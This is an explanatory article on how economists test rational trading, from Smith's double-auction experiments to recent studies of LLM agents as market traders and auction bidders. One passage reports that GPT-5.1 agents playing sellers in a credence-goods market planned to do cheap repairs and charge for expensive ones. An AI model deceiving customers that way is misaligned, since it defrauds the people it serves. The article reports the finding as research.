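# Whether LLM agents behave as rational bargainers and traders in controlled market experiments

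## How do economists test whether people trade rationally?

Experimental economists study markets, auctions and bargaining by running them under controlled conditions, usually with volunteers who trade for money under fixed rules. Edward Chamberlin published an early experiment in 1948. Vernon Smith, who had taken part in one of Chamberlin's markets and later shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, did more than anyone to make the method standard. Since 2024 researchers have also used LLM agents as traders. To run an LLM agent, an experimenter repeatedly prompts a large language model, a program trained on text, and carries out its replies as actions such as bids and offers. Researchers judge how well these agents trade by standards that economists developed in experiments with people.

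### The missing number

Suppose a woman pays $40 for a lamp at a street market. If the lamp is worth $60 to her, she has gained $20, and might have gained more by haggling. If it is worth $35 to her, she has made a mistake. An onlooker who sees only the price can't tell which is true. Inferring from the purchase that the lamp is worth at least $40 to her would assume that she trades rationally, which is what he is trying to find out.

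A homegrown value is what a good is worth to a person for her own reasons. Smith replaced homegrown values with numbers that the experimenter chooses. The good is an abstract "unit" with no use of its own. Each buyer gets a card with an amount on it, say $3.25, and the experimenter promises to pay her that amount for a unit, minus what she paid for it. Each seller gets a card with a cost and earns the price minus that cost. The amount on the card is the trader's induced value (some papers call it the reservation price), and it lets the experimenter calculate exactly how much each trader gained.

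Smith set out the theory behind this in 1976. It rests on one observation about money. Let M(a) be the money that a trader earns from an action a, and U(M) the satisfaction she gets from that money. The experimenter cannot observe U. But if U rises whenever M rises, the action that makes U(M(a)) largest is the same action that makes M(a) largest, and the shape of U drops out. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, works through the case of a buyer who can take several units. The experimenter pays her R(q) for q units, and she buys them at a price p each, so her satisfaction is U(R(q) − pq). At the best quantity the slope of this expression is zero:

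(R′(q) − p) · U′ = 0

Since U′ is positive, R′(q) must equal p, so she should keep buying until the payment she receives for one more unit has fallen to the price. The experimenter wrote the function R and therefore knows her demand at every price without knowing anything about her tastes. With a single unit, the rule is simply to buy if the price is below the number on the card.

### Smith's five conditions

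All of this holds only if the subject and the experiment meet certain conditions. Smith listed five in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982), and Healy goes through each in *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), a set of lecture slides on experimental design.

Nonsatiation means that the subject always prefers more of the reward to less. Saliency means that the reward depends on what she does, in a way she understands. A buyer's reward is salient if she keeps her value minus the price, but a flat fee for turning up is not, because she gets it however badly she trades. Dominance means that the reward outweighs anything else she cares about during the session, such as boredom or effort. To help ensure this, experimenters often add a small commission on every trade, so that a buyer who stands to gain only a cent or two still bothers to bid. Smith paid a five-cent commission in two of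 the experiments in his 1980 paper.

Privacy means that each trader knows only her own payoffs. A seller who doesn't know that the buyer will make a two-dollar profit has no reason to refuse the deal out of resentment. Parallelism, the last of the five, is the claim that laboratory results also hold outside the laboratory when the relevant conditions are similar. For example, if letting both buyers and sellers call out prices makes a classroom market more stable, it should also make a commodity exchange more stable.

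The experimenter can arrange saliency and privacy with clear instructions and face-down cards, and she can achieve dominance by paying more. But she has to assume nonsatiation, because it depends on what the subject wants. If a buyer passes up a dollar of profit, the buyer either made a mistake or did not much want the dollar, and economists using this method assume it was a mistake. That assumption is usually safe when the subjects are people and the profits are cash. Smith conceded some exceptions, since people find trading tiring, some enjoy the game for its own sake, and some care what the others earn. He also thought that imaginary profits could replace real ones if people enjoy a large imaginary profit more than a small one, though he expected the results to depend more on who ran the experiment and who took part.

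Economists disagree about who has to prove parallelism, the claim that behaviour in the laboratory carries over to the field. Smith argued that anyone who calls an experiment unrealistic should bring field data suggesting that people behave differently outside the laboratory, and that without such data the objection is speculation. Healy makes a weaker claim for experiments, which he takes from the economist Alvin Roth. He says they supply provocative examples that are worth considering in the field, with no guarantee that they carry over.

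### One market, worked in full

The first test in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) used a market of 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each of whom could trade one unit per round. The buyers' values ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, and the sellers' costs were the same eleven numbers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) later ran LLM agents in the same market.

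Economists rank buyers from highest to lowest value and sellers from lowest to highest cost, then pair them in that order. A pair's surplus, or gain from trade, is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost.

| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.50 |
| 3 | $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 | $6.00 |
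| 4 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| 5 | $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 | $7.50 |
| 6 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $7.50 |
| 7 | $1.75 | $2.25 | −$0.50 | $7.00 |

The largest surplus this market can yield is $7.50, which the first five trades produce. The sixth adds nothing, because the seller's cost and the buyer's value are both $2.00. The seventh reduces the surplus by $0.50, and each of the remaining four would reduce it by more.

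The competitive equilibrium is the price at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. At $1.90, six buyers have values high enough to buy, but only five sellers have costs low enough to sell, so one buyer goes without and has reason to offer more. At $2.10, six sellers are willing to trade but only five buyers are, so one seller has reason to accept less. The two sides match only at $2.00, with six on each, counting one buyer and one seller who would gain nothing from trading and are indifferent to it. The predicted price is therefore $2.00, and the predicted quantity is 6. No trader can work this out at the start, because each knows only their own value or cost, which is one of twenty-two such numbers in the market.

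Total surplus depends only on which people trade, not on the price. If the buyer with $3.25 buys from the seller with $0.75 at a price p, her gain is 3.25 − p and his is p − 0.75, which add up to $2.50 whatever p is. At $2.00 they gain $1.25 each, and at $3.00 she gains $0.25 and he gains $2.25.

Economists measure allocative efficiency, the surplus traders realise as a share of the maximum possible, here $7.50. It can fall short in two ways. First, a profitable trade may not happen: if pair 3 runs out of time while haggling, $1.50 is lost and efficiency is 80 per cent. Second, traders may be badly matched, which is harder to spot. Suppose the $3.25 buyer pays $2.75 to the seller whose cost is $2.25, and the buyer whose value is $1.75 pays $1.25 to the seller whose cost is $0.75. Each of the four gains $0.50, for a total of $2.00. But the $3.25 buyer and the $0.75 seller could have made $2.50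 by trading with each other while the other two stayed out. If everyone else trades as in the table, the total surplus is $7.00, or 93 per cent of the maximum. Smith pointed out an extreme case: the $3.25 buyer could buy from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on down to the last pair. Everyone would trade without taking a loss, but the surplus would be zero.

The other standard measure concerns prices. Price dispersion, written α, is the standard deviation of the trade prices around the equilibrium price, as a percentage of that price:

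α = 100 · σ₀ / P₀

If the equilibrium price is $2.00, trades at $1.80, $1.90 and $2.20 miss it by 20, 10 and 20 cents. The squares of these misses, in dollars, are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04. Their average is 0.03, and the square root of that is about 0.173. Dividing by 2.00 and multiplying by 100 gives an α of about 8.7. Because α measures distance from the equilibrium price, not from the average price, three trades at $1.80 would give an α of 10 even though the prices do not vary.

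Neither measure can replace the other. A round with a single trade at $2.00 has a perfect α of zero, but the traders may have captured almost none of the surplus. A round in which the first five pairs all trade is fully efficient, but its α is slightly below 25 if some of the first four pairs trade at $1.50 and the others at $2.50, since pair 5 has to settle between $1.75 and $2.25.

### The double auction, and what people did in it

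Chamberlin had let his buyers and sellers walk around and haggle in pairs for one round. In Smith's market, any buyer could raise a hand at any time and call out a bid for everyone to hear, and any seller could do the same with an asking price. A buyer holding a $2.50 card might shout "Buy at $1.00", and a seller with a $1.50 card might answer "Sell at $3.60". Anyone on the other side could accept. The two who made a deal dropped out until the next round, and the rest continued until bids and offers stopped producing deals, which took five to ten minutes. Smith then reopened the market with the same cards, so that people could use what they had just seen.

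This is a double auction, in which both sides quote prices and a trade occurs when a bid and an ask meet. Computerised versions usually keep a record of the best quotes. Struski and colleagues' version has at most one standing bid (the highest so far) and one standing ask (the lowest so far), and the gap between them is the spread. Suppose the standing bid is $1.60 and the standing ask is $2.30. A new bid of $1.55 has no effect because it is below $1.60. A bid of $1.80 becomes the standing bid and narrows the spread to $0.50. A bid of $2.40 exceeds the ask, so the trade happens immediately at the seller's price of $2.30.

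With people, Smith's first test went as follows.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Average price | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 | $2.03 |
| Trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Prices could have fallen anywhere between $0.75 and $3.25, but they stayed between $1.70 and $2.25 throughout and moved closer to the $2.00 equilibrium over successive rounds. None of the traders knew the equilibrium, and there were only 22 of them, whereas textbook theory at the time usually assumed an indefinitely large number.

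In 1962 Smith counted the trades made by buyers whose values were below the equilibrium price of $2.00 and by sellers whose costs were above it. He did not calculate efficiency, but his counts show what the surplus was in one round and the most it could have been in another. In round 5 there were six trades, none involving such a buyer or seller, so the traders must have been exactly those in pairs 1 to 6 and the surplus the full $7.50. In round 4 there were seven trades, and one such buyer and one such seller took part, so the surplus was at most $7.00. This is the mismatch described above or a worse one, yet α barely moved in that round.

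Smith ran ten tests with various supply and demand schedules, and prices moved strongly towards the predicted equilibrium in eight of them. His subjects were mostly second- and third-year undergraduates in engineering, economics and business, and he did not pay them. He said it was premature to generalise from ten experiments.

In test 4 every seller had the same cost, $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price. Selling at that price brought no profit, so the sellers held out for more, and prices settled about twenty cents above it. Smith later repeated the design with cash payments and, as he had earlier proposed, added five cents for each completed trade. By the third round every trade was at $3.10. This result was an early demonstration of why dominance is on the list.

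In test 8, Smith changed the rules instead. For four rounds, only sellers could call out prices, and buyers could only accept or refuse. Prices were high in the first round, but then buyers refused high offers, sellers undercut one another, and prices stayed below the equilibrium, even though one would expect the rule to favour sellers. α rose from 2.9 in the second round to 7.4 in the third and 7.0 in the fourth. When Smith let buyers quote again, prices immediately moved back towards equilibrium.

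### How clever do the traders have to be?

If a change in the rules can spoil the result, the rules may be responsible for much of it. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) by replacing the people in a double auction with programs that picked their bids and asks at random. These zero-intelligence traders had no memory or strategy and did not try to make a profit. In the constrained version, a buyer could not bid above its value, and a seller could not ask below its cost. With that restriction alone, allocative efficiency came close to 100 per cent, about what human traders achieve.

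This is surprising, because the restriction by itself guarantees very little. The market in which every trader deals with his twin and the surplus is zero also satisfies it. What does the sorting is the restriction together with the auction, and the 11-by-11 market shows how. Let prices run from zero to $4.00. A random buyer with value v bids anywhere between zero and v, and a random seller with cost c asks anywhere between c and $4.00. For v above c, the chance that one such bid meets one such ask is

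(v − c)² / (2 · v · (4 − c))

This chance is about 30 per cent for the strongest buyer and the strongest seller. It is about 9 per cent for the strongest buyer and the seller with a cost of $2.25, who are a bad match, and 2.5 per cent for pair 5. So the people with the most to gain from each other tend to trade first and leave, although none of them is pursuing a goal. Without the restriction, everyone picks from the whole range and the chance is one half for any buyer and any seller, so who trades is pure luck. The average trade then gains nothing, because the average value and the average cost in this market are both $2.00.

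In *Zero Is Not Enough*, a 1997 reply to Gode and Sunder, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued that when random traders produce an average price near the equilibrium, the cause is the shape of the supply and demand schedules. In the 11-by-11 market, replacing every price p with 4 − p turns the buyers' values into the sellers' costs and vice versa. The market is therefore symmetric around the equilibrium price of $2.00, so random prices average $2.00 too. In asymmetric markets, Cliff and Bruten found that the random traders' average price missed the equilibrium. They then gave the programs a simple rule for adjusting their target profit in response to recent quotes and trades, and prices converged much as they do with people.

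Smith's test 4 is a case of this kind. Random sellers who may not ask for less than $3.10 will nearly always ask for more, in the tenth round as in the first. His paid subjects, by contrast, made all their third-round trades at $3.10. If prices move towards the equilibrium over time in a market without a convenient symmetry, that is therefore decent evidence that the traders are adjusting to something. High efficiency is not decent evidence of adjustment, and it does not prove that traders are rational. Nor does low efficiency prove that they are irrational, since two shrewd bargainers who each hold out for a better price can run out of time and lose the whole gain.

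In his Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics*, Smith (2002) distinguished constructivist rationality, which people reason out deliberately, from ecological rationality, the order that emerges from rules and practice without anyone having designed it.

### Three meanings of "rational"

Even for a single trader, "rational" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

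The weakest test of rationality is whether a trader avoids losing trades, which economists check by comparing each price with the value or cost on the trader's card. The test is informative about the trader only when the rules permit losses. Gode and Sunder's restricted random programs pass it by construction because they cannot trade at a loss, and Smith's students passed it because his instructions forbade them to do so.

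Economists more often use "rational" to mean choosing the best action given one's beliefs. Suppose the buyer with the $3.25 card faces a standing ask of $2.10. She can accept and earn $1.15 for certain, or bid $1.90 and earn either $1.35 or nothing. Bidding is the better choice if she thinks her chance of success is above 1.15/1.35, or about 85 per cent. The experimenter knows her induced value and can see every quote, but cannot call her bid a mistake without knowing what she expected the sellers to do. The experimenter has to ask her, infer her expectations from the history of the market, or avoid the problem by using an auction in which the best bid is the same whatever the rivals do.

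The third meaning is consistency, which requires that a person's choices all fit one ranking of the outcomes. Someone who picks A over B and B over C should not then pick C over A. Economists infer this ranking from a person's choices, a method called revealed preference, and the ranking does not have to put profit first. A buyer who always gives the seller half of her gain because she likes people to do well is consistent, but she fails the profit standard because she earns less than she could in every round. A program that bids at random fails both standards. It is inconsistent because it may bid $0.40 and then $3.00 in the same situation. To tell a generous buyer from an erratic one, an experimenter needs many choices by the same trader at different prices and payoffs, and one round with one unit to trade provides very few.

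## What changes when the trader is a language model?

An LLM agent can easily supply the many repeated choices that a test of consistency needs, because it does not get tired and a session takes minutes and costs little. Researchers run these experiments for two different reasons, and what the choices are evidence of depends on the reason.

### Stand-ins for people, or traders in their own right

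In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed using language models as stand-ins for people. They called such a model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economics who rationally pursues his own goals. They argue that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has absorbed a good deal about how people haggle, shop and judge prices, so an economist can describe a situation to it and see what it does. In one simulation, they asked GPT-4 whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, which about 82 per cent of people had called unfair in a 1986 survey. GPT-4 always called the increase unfair when the prompt gave it left-wing views, and was more tolerant when the prompt made it a conservative or a libertarian. They think such simulations are closer to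 economic theory than to evidence about people, because they are a cheap way to generate hypotheses that must still be tested on human subjects.

Other researchers want to know how well the model itself trades, since people are starting to let such models buy and sell for them. Human results are still a useful benchmark for this, but the model doesn't have to match them. Struski and colleagues mainly want to know how well the models trade, but they add that anyone who wants to use LLM agents as stand-ins for people should first check them against human data where it exists.

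LLM agents can trade well without behaving like people. If they traded at $2.00 from the first minute in Smith's 11-by-11 market, they would be excellent traders but a poor imitation of his students, who needed several rounds to get close. Horton and colleagues found a real example when they asked models to value gambles that won or lost $50 with a given probability. People tend to overvalue a small chance of winning and undervalue a large one. The more capable models mostly gave the average payoff instead, which is $50 times the probability. These models showed the human pattern most clearly when the prompt described them as "very bad at math".

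### One decision, step by step

Struski and colleagues published their prompts, so we can follow a single decision from start to finish. Suppose the market is in the second of its five rounds, with a standing bid of $1.70 and ask of $2.20.

1. The program that runs the market picks a trader at random from those who have not yet traded in this round. Say it picks the buyer whose induced value is $2.50.
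2. The program sends the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that stays the same throughout. It gives the agent's role, the number of buyers and sellers, the trading rules and the number of rounds. It defines a buyer's profit as the reservation price (the induced value) minus the price paid, and adds: "Your goal is to maximize your profit."
3. A user prompt follows, which changes every turn. It contains the history of the market, the agent's own past offers and what became of them, the round number and the two standing quotes. Then comes the reservation price, $2.50, with the warning "Under no condition can you buy above your reservation price."
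4. The prompt ends with a question: does the agent want to announce a bid, and if so, at what price? The bid must be above the standing bid and no higher than the reservation price.
5. The model replies in text, and the program turns the reply into an order. A bid of $1.71 becomes the new standing bid and earns $0.79 if a seller later accepts it. A bid of $2.20 buys the unit at once and earns $0.30.
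6. The program adds the result to the history and picks the next trader.

In these prompts, $2.50 is both a limit that the agent must never cross and the figure from which it calculates its profit. In economic theory, the profit goal would be enough, because a buyer who wants profit has no reason to pay more than $2.50. Yet the limit appears three times, two of them just before the reply, while the profit goal appears only in the system prompt.

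An agent that bids $2.50 every time obeys the limit and earns nothing. So if an agent never trades at a loss, that shows only that it follows an instruction, as with Smith's students. Evidence that an agent wants profit has to come from the choices it makes within the limit. The agents here are at least able to break the rule, because the software lets a losing trade go through despite the word "can" in the warning.

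The system prompt also instructs a buyer to buy a unit "at the lowest possible price". That amounts to maximising profit if the buyer is certain to trade, but for a buyer who could take a sure $0.30 now, it sounds more like advice to hold out. The prompt does not mention that a buyer who never trades earns nothing, and it gives no guidance on weighing a better price against the risk of not trading. The prompt in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) covers both points. It states the item's value to the buyer and that not buying pays 0, and it instructs the buyer to choose the bid with the highest *expected* payoff, meaning the payoff multiplied by the chance of getting it.

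Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran a smaller market of four buyers and four sellers under five trading rules. All three studies report on a "double auction", but they set it up differently.

| | Struski and colleagues | *Who Should Know What?* | Chupilkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bid above the buyer's value | can trade, at a loss | is invalid | is lowered to the value |
| When traders act | one at a time, drawn at random, for up to 300 turns a round | all at once | once each per period, in random order |
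| Rivals' current quotes | visible | hidden | visible |

Software that lowers a trader's bid can hide a mistake. If a buyer with a value of 100 bids 120, Chupilkin's software enters a bid of 100, which looks sensible and is more likely to trade than any other bid that avoids a loss. The label given to a market also matters. In *Who Should Know What?*, the program collects all the bids and asks before matching the highest bids with the lowest asks. Chupilkin calls that a call market and tested it separately. With the same models, values and costs, his traders realised 88.6 per cent of the possible surplus in the call market and 71.5 per cent in the double auction.

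### What stands in for Smith's conditions

Smith had to assume nonsatiation, that his subjects would always prefer more money to less. LLM agents are not paid. Instead, the experimenter writes their preferences into the prompt and can easily change them. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, did this with GPT-5.1 in a market where sellers know better than customers what the customers need, as in car repair. In a single round with no rule against it, sellers who were given no objective, or told to maximise their own payoff, always planned to do the cheap job and charge for the expensive one. This cheating almost disappeared when the prompt told them to care only about fairness or about the total payoff. So when an agent passes up a dollar of profit, the economist can no longer simply call it a mistake, because the agent may not have adopted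 the goal in the prompt.

Saliency requires a reward and a subject who understands how to earn it. Understanding is easy to check. Erlei and Meub gave their agents comprehension questions, as experimenters do with people, and GPT-5.1 answered all of them correctly. Providing a reward is harder. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tries to do so in a set of gambles played for tokens. The prompt may state that the model's final tokens determine how many extra processor cores the recipient gets, how strongly the recipient's later answers are steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person receives, at ten dollars a token. These stakes are more interesting than an imaginary profit. But unlike a student, who can take the cash home, the model still learns of its reward by reading a sentence in the prompt.

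As for dominance, an LLM agent presumably doesn't get bored, but other instructions in the prompt and habits from training, such as being agreeable or splitting things evenly, can outweigh the profit instruction. An experimenter can raise the pay for people, but it is not obvious that increasing an LLM agent's imaginary profit tenfold has any effect. Struski and colleagues' prompt may accidentally have the same effect as Smith's five-cent commission, since an agent whose "task" is to buy a unit has some reason to buy even at zero profit. They did not test this.

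Whether traders' reservation prices stay private depends on the software. Struski and colleagues tell each agent in its prompt that nobody else knows its reservation price. This is true as long as the program makes a separate call to the model for each trader and puts only that trader's value in the prompt. If one conversation played all the traders, every value would be in the model's context. Agents that explain their bids, as Chupilkin's do in a "reasoning" field, could also reveal their values if the explanations were included in the public history. Reservation prices are easier to keep secret from language models than from people, who can glance at a neighbour's card, but a programming error would expose all the values at once.

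The kind of parallelism an experiment needs depends on its aim. If the agents are stand-ins for people, their behaviour has to carry over to people, a much longer step than Smith's from students to commodity brokers. If they are studied as traders in their own right, their behaviour has to carry over to agents in real markets. That step is shorter in one way, since the same model may trade in both places, but its instructions will differ and the model may too. Chupilkin warns that companies change their models over time, so even an exact rerun may not give the same numbers.

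### Copies of one trader

In each of Struski and colleagues' markets, all 22 traders were the same model. Among 22 people, some buyers are too eager and others too stubborn, so their errors partly cancel out. But if a model tends to raise its bid by only a cent, every buyer in the market has that tendency.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much copies have in common. Their agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. If N agents make errors with an average correlation of ρ between any two of them, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

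N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

For ten copies of a small Llama model with a ρ of 0.70, N_eff is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is also about 1.4. Forty copies did no better than one agent answering alone. Mixing models helped somewhat, because errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.40, which gives ten agents an N_eff of 2.2. The questions had right answers and the models were small, so 1.4 is not a reliable estimate for bids in a double auction, where traders also have different values. But the reason for the correlation still applies. A market may even make the problem worse, because the copies also read the same price history. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out that shared errors can then build on one another.

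*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites coordination games in which Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues rewarded players for choosing differently from one another. Human players did so, but LLM players' choices stayed about as similar as before.

Horton and colleagues consider the objection that a single model can provide only one observation. They reply that prompts can turn it into many different agents, much as an experimenter gives a subject a card that sets her production cost at 15 tokens. They are partly right, because different cards create different buyers and sellers, which is all a supply and demand schedule requires. But in a human experiment the people holding the cards also differ, and statisticians rely on that variation when they generalise from a sample to people at large.

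The same problem affects repeated runs. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that fresh replies to the same prompt may be independent draws from one model's range of replies, but they are not independent in the way different people are. Counting them as participants makes the sample look larger than it is. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), the right unit to count depends on the question. Struski and colleagues have ten observations, one per run, if they ask how one GPT model trades with their prompt, but only three, one per model, if they ask how language models trade.

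Survey statisticians correct for this with a "design effect", 1 + ρ · (n − 1), where n is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Begin and colleagues divide by the same expression. Chupilkin has 200 observations for each trading rule, 50 from each of four models. If observations from the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 25.5, and the 200 observations would be worth about eight. His results suggest that the models do differ a great deal. Gemini realised all of the surplus in the call market and 35.2 per cent in the double auction, whereas Claude Sonnet realised 63.8 and 81.4 per cent. Studies that each used only one of these two models would have reached opposite conclusions about which rule works better. Even with 11 to 20 models, according to *GYROval* (2026), tests that should give a false alarm 5 per cent of the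 time give one 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

Human experiments have a milder version of this problem, since Smith's five rounds with the same students were not independent either. But he could run another session with 22 new people, while another LLM run uses the same trader with a different random seed.

### Traders who may have read the paper

Language models train on published research, very likely including Smith's 1962 paper. If an agent recognised Smith's first test in Struski and colleagues' market, it could in principle know all 22 numbers and the $2.00 equilibrium, and the numbers would no longer be private. Their markets did not settle at $2.00, which suggests that the agents were not simply recalling the answer.

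How much memorisation matters again depends on the aim. Horton and colleagues argue that it is not bad in itself. A student who has memorised the answer to one game will fail when the payoffs change, but one who has memorised the definition of an equilibrium can apply it to new games. When models stand in for people, training on social scientists' findings may even improve the imitation. In a test of trading skill, a model can fairly use general knowledge of auctions, as a professional trader would, but not memorised results of the same experiment.

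*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) shows how to distinguish a model that remembers how people usually play a game from one that calculates the payoffs. It tests whether models outside the experiment can name the game from its instructions. It also runs each game with a new cover story, with shifted numbers, and with payoffs that make the well-known human result unprofitable. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing, and people usually accept offers close to an even split. In the altered version, the player who refuses gets 40 points, so a responder that calculates the payoffs refuses an offer of 37, while one that follows the usual human behaviour accepts it.

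Researchers could easily alter Smith's market in a similar way. Adding $1.37 to every value and every cost would raise the equilibrium price from $2.00 to $3.37 without changing the possible gains from trade. An agent that relied on its memory of the $2.00 price would then be off by $1.37.

### Settings that people do not have

An LLM agent remembers nothing from one call to the next unless the program puts it in the prompt. Apparent learning over several rounds comes from the model reading a longer history, and the experimenter sets its length. Struski and colleagues include every offer since the start of the session, which could come to 1,500 lines by the end of the fifth round. Erlei and Meub's agents see only a record of their own past rounds. An agent that fails to improve may be a poor learner, or it may have missed the useful lines among hundreds of others.

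The experimenter also controls the order in which traders act. In Smith's classroom, a buyer with a lot to gain could shout first. Struski and colleagues' program draws the next trader at random, so eagerness can affect the price an agent offers but not how soon it offers it. With 22 traders and 300 turns per round, each trader gets about 14 turns if nobody leaves early. The prompt mentions a cap on orders but doesn't give the number, so an agent that holds out for a better price has to guess how long it can wait.

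Models do seem to fill such gaps with guesses. Horton and colleagues simulated hiring decisions with 43 models and measured how much a $15 minimum wage raised the hourly pay of the person hired. The increase was $1.31 when the prompt did not mention the usual wage for the job, and $1.98, about 50% more, when it gave the usual wage as $12. Because trying another wording costs almost nothing, a researcher could also keep rewording the prompt until she gets the result she wants. Horton and colleagues recommend running every experiment with many wordings and publishing the code.

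Finally, a language model has a temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters into its choice of each next word. At zero, the model gives nearly the same reply every time, and its replies vary more as the setting rises. Struski and colleagues kept the default of 1, and Erlei and Meub also used 1. In Begin and colleagues' prediction market, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between copies from 0.85 to 0.54. This makes a market of copies a little more like a crowd, but it also makes it harder to test whether a trader's choices fit one ranking. An agent that picks A over B in one trial and B over A in the next may have no stable preference, or the temperature setting may have caused the reversal. Setting the temperature to zero does not settle the question, because an agent can make the same inconsistent set of choices every time.

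## Do LLM agents bid correctly when the best bid is known?

An experimenter needs many choices to test an agent for consistency, but can judge a single bid in some auctions where one seller offers one item to several buyers. Under certain payment rules, economists can calculate the right bid from the bidder's induced value alone, which they cannot do in a double auction.

### Why a second-price bidder should bid her value

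In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid in secret. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder's value is $30. Her profit depends on her own bid and on the highest bid among her rivals:

| Highest rival bid | She bids $25 | She bids $30 | She bids $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $27 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| $33 | $0 | $0 | −$3 |

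The $30 bid does at least as well as the others in every row, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. Bidding less can only make her miss a purchase at a price below $30, and bidding more can only win her the item at a price above $30. William Vickrey published this argument in 1961. Economists call such a bid a dominant strategy, a term unrelated to Smith's dominance condition. Her beliefs about her rivals and her attitude to risk make no difference, so any other bid is a mistake if she wants money.

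The mistake can be cheap, though. Suppose she has two rivals who bid their values, and each value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $49. She then earns about $3.75 on average by bidding $30 and $3.47 by bidding $25. Bidding $5 too low costs her about 28 cents on average, so she has little chance to learn from experience.

### First-price auctions and the winner's curse

In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid. Bidding her full value would earn her nothing, so she has to bid less, and how much less depends on her rivals. Suppose there are n bidders, with values spread evenly upwards from zero, and each rival bids some fixed fraction of his value. Her chance of beating one rival is then proportional to her bid b, and her chance of beating all n − 1 of them is proportional to bⁿ⁻¹. If her value is v, her average profit is proportional to

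(v − b) · bⁿ⁻¹

which is largest at b = (n − 1)/n · v. With three bidders and a value of $30, she should bid $20. The rivals' fraction drops out, so the answer is $20 whether they bid 70 or 95 per cent of their values. If everyone follows this rule, nobody gains by departing from it, which makes it an equilibrium. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) derives the general version, in which she bids what the highest rival value would be on average if all of them were below her own.

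The formula is for risk-neutral bidders, who care only about average profit. A risk-averse bidder would accept a smaller profit to win more often, so a bid of $24 isn't necessarily a mistake.

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. The usual example is drilling rights, where each oil company has its own estimate of how much oil is there. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high. If the winner didn't allow for this in its bid, it overpays, which economists call the winner's curse.

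*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses a simple case that Avery and Kagel tested on people in 1997. In a second-price auction, two bidders each see a different amount between $1 and $4, and the item is worth the sum of the two. A bidder who sees $2 might reason that the other amount averages $2.50, and bid $4.50. But if her rival reasons the same way, she wins only when he has seen less than $2, and she loses 50 cents every time. For example, if he has seen $1.50, he bids $4.00, and she pays that for an item worth $3.50.

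The necessary correction grows with the number of bidders. If each estimate is equally likely to miss the true value by any amount up to ε in either direction, the highest of n estimates is too high by (n − 1)/(n + 1) · ε on average. If ε is $10, the average overestimate is $6 with four bidders and $7.50 with seven.

### How far off were the agents?

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested LLM agents in all of these auctions in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, earlier titled *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*. Their September 2026 revision covers more than 1,000 auctions and five models. Four of the models answer more or less directly, while the fifth, GPT-5-mini, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. Each agent is instructed to maximise its expected profit, and it writes a short plan before it bids.

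They measure error as the average distance between the actual bid and the theoretical one, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. If the right bids average $50, an error of 10 per cent means the agents miss by $5 on average. They use a different scale for common-value auctions, so those rows are comparable only with each other.

| Error, per cent | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
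|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 38.2 | 0.1 |
| Second-price | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 54.9 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 53 | 1.4 |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | too few bids | too few bids | no bids |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | too few bids | 1.3 | too few bids | no bids |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 30.2 |
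| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |

("Related values" share a common part, so a bidder with a high value can expect her rivals' values to be high too.)

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did much worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. The human column is approximate because Shah and colleagues did not have the individual bids from the older experiments and reconstructed them from published averages and frequencies. They use the results only to rank the formats by difficulty. The first-price figure is especially uncertain because the reconstruction puts people's bids almost at their full values, which would have left the winners with hardly any profit.

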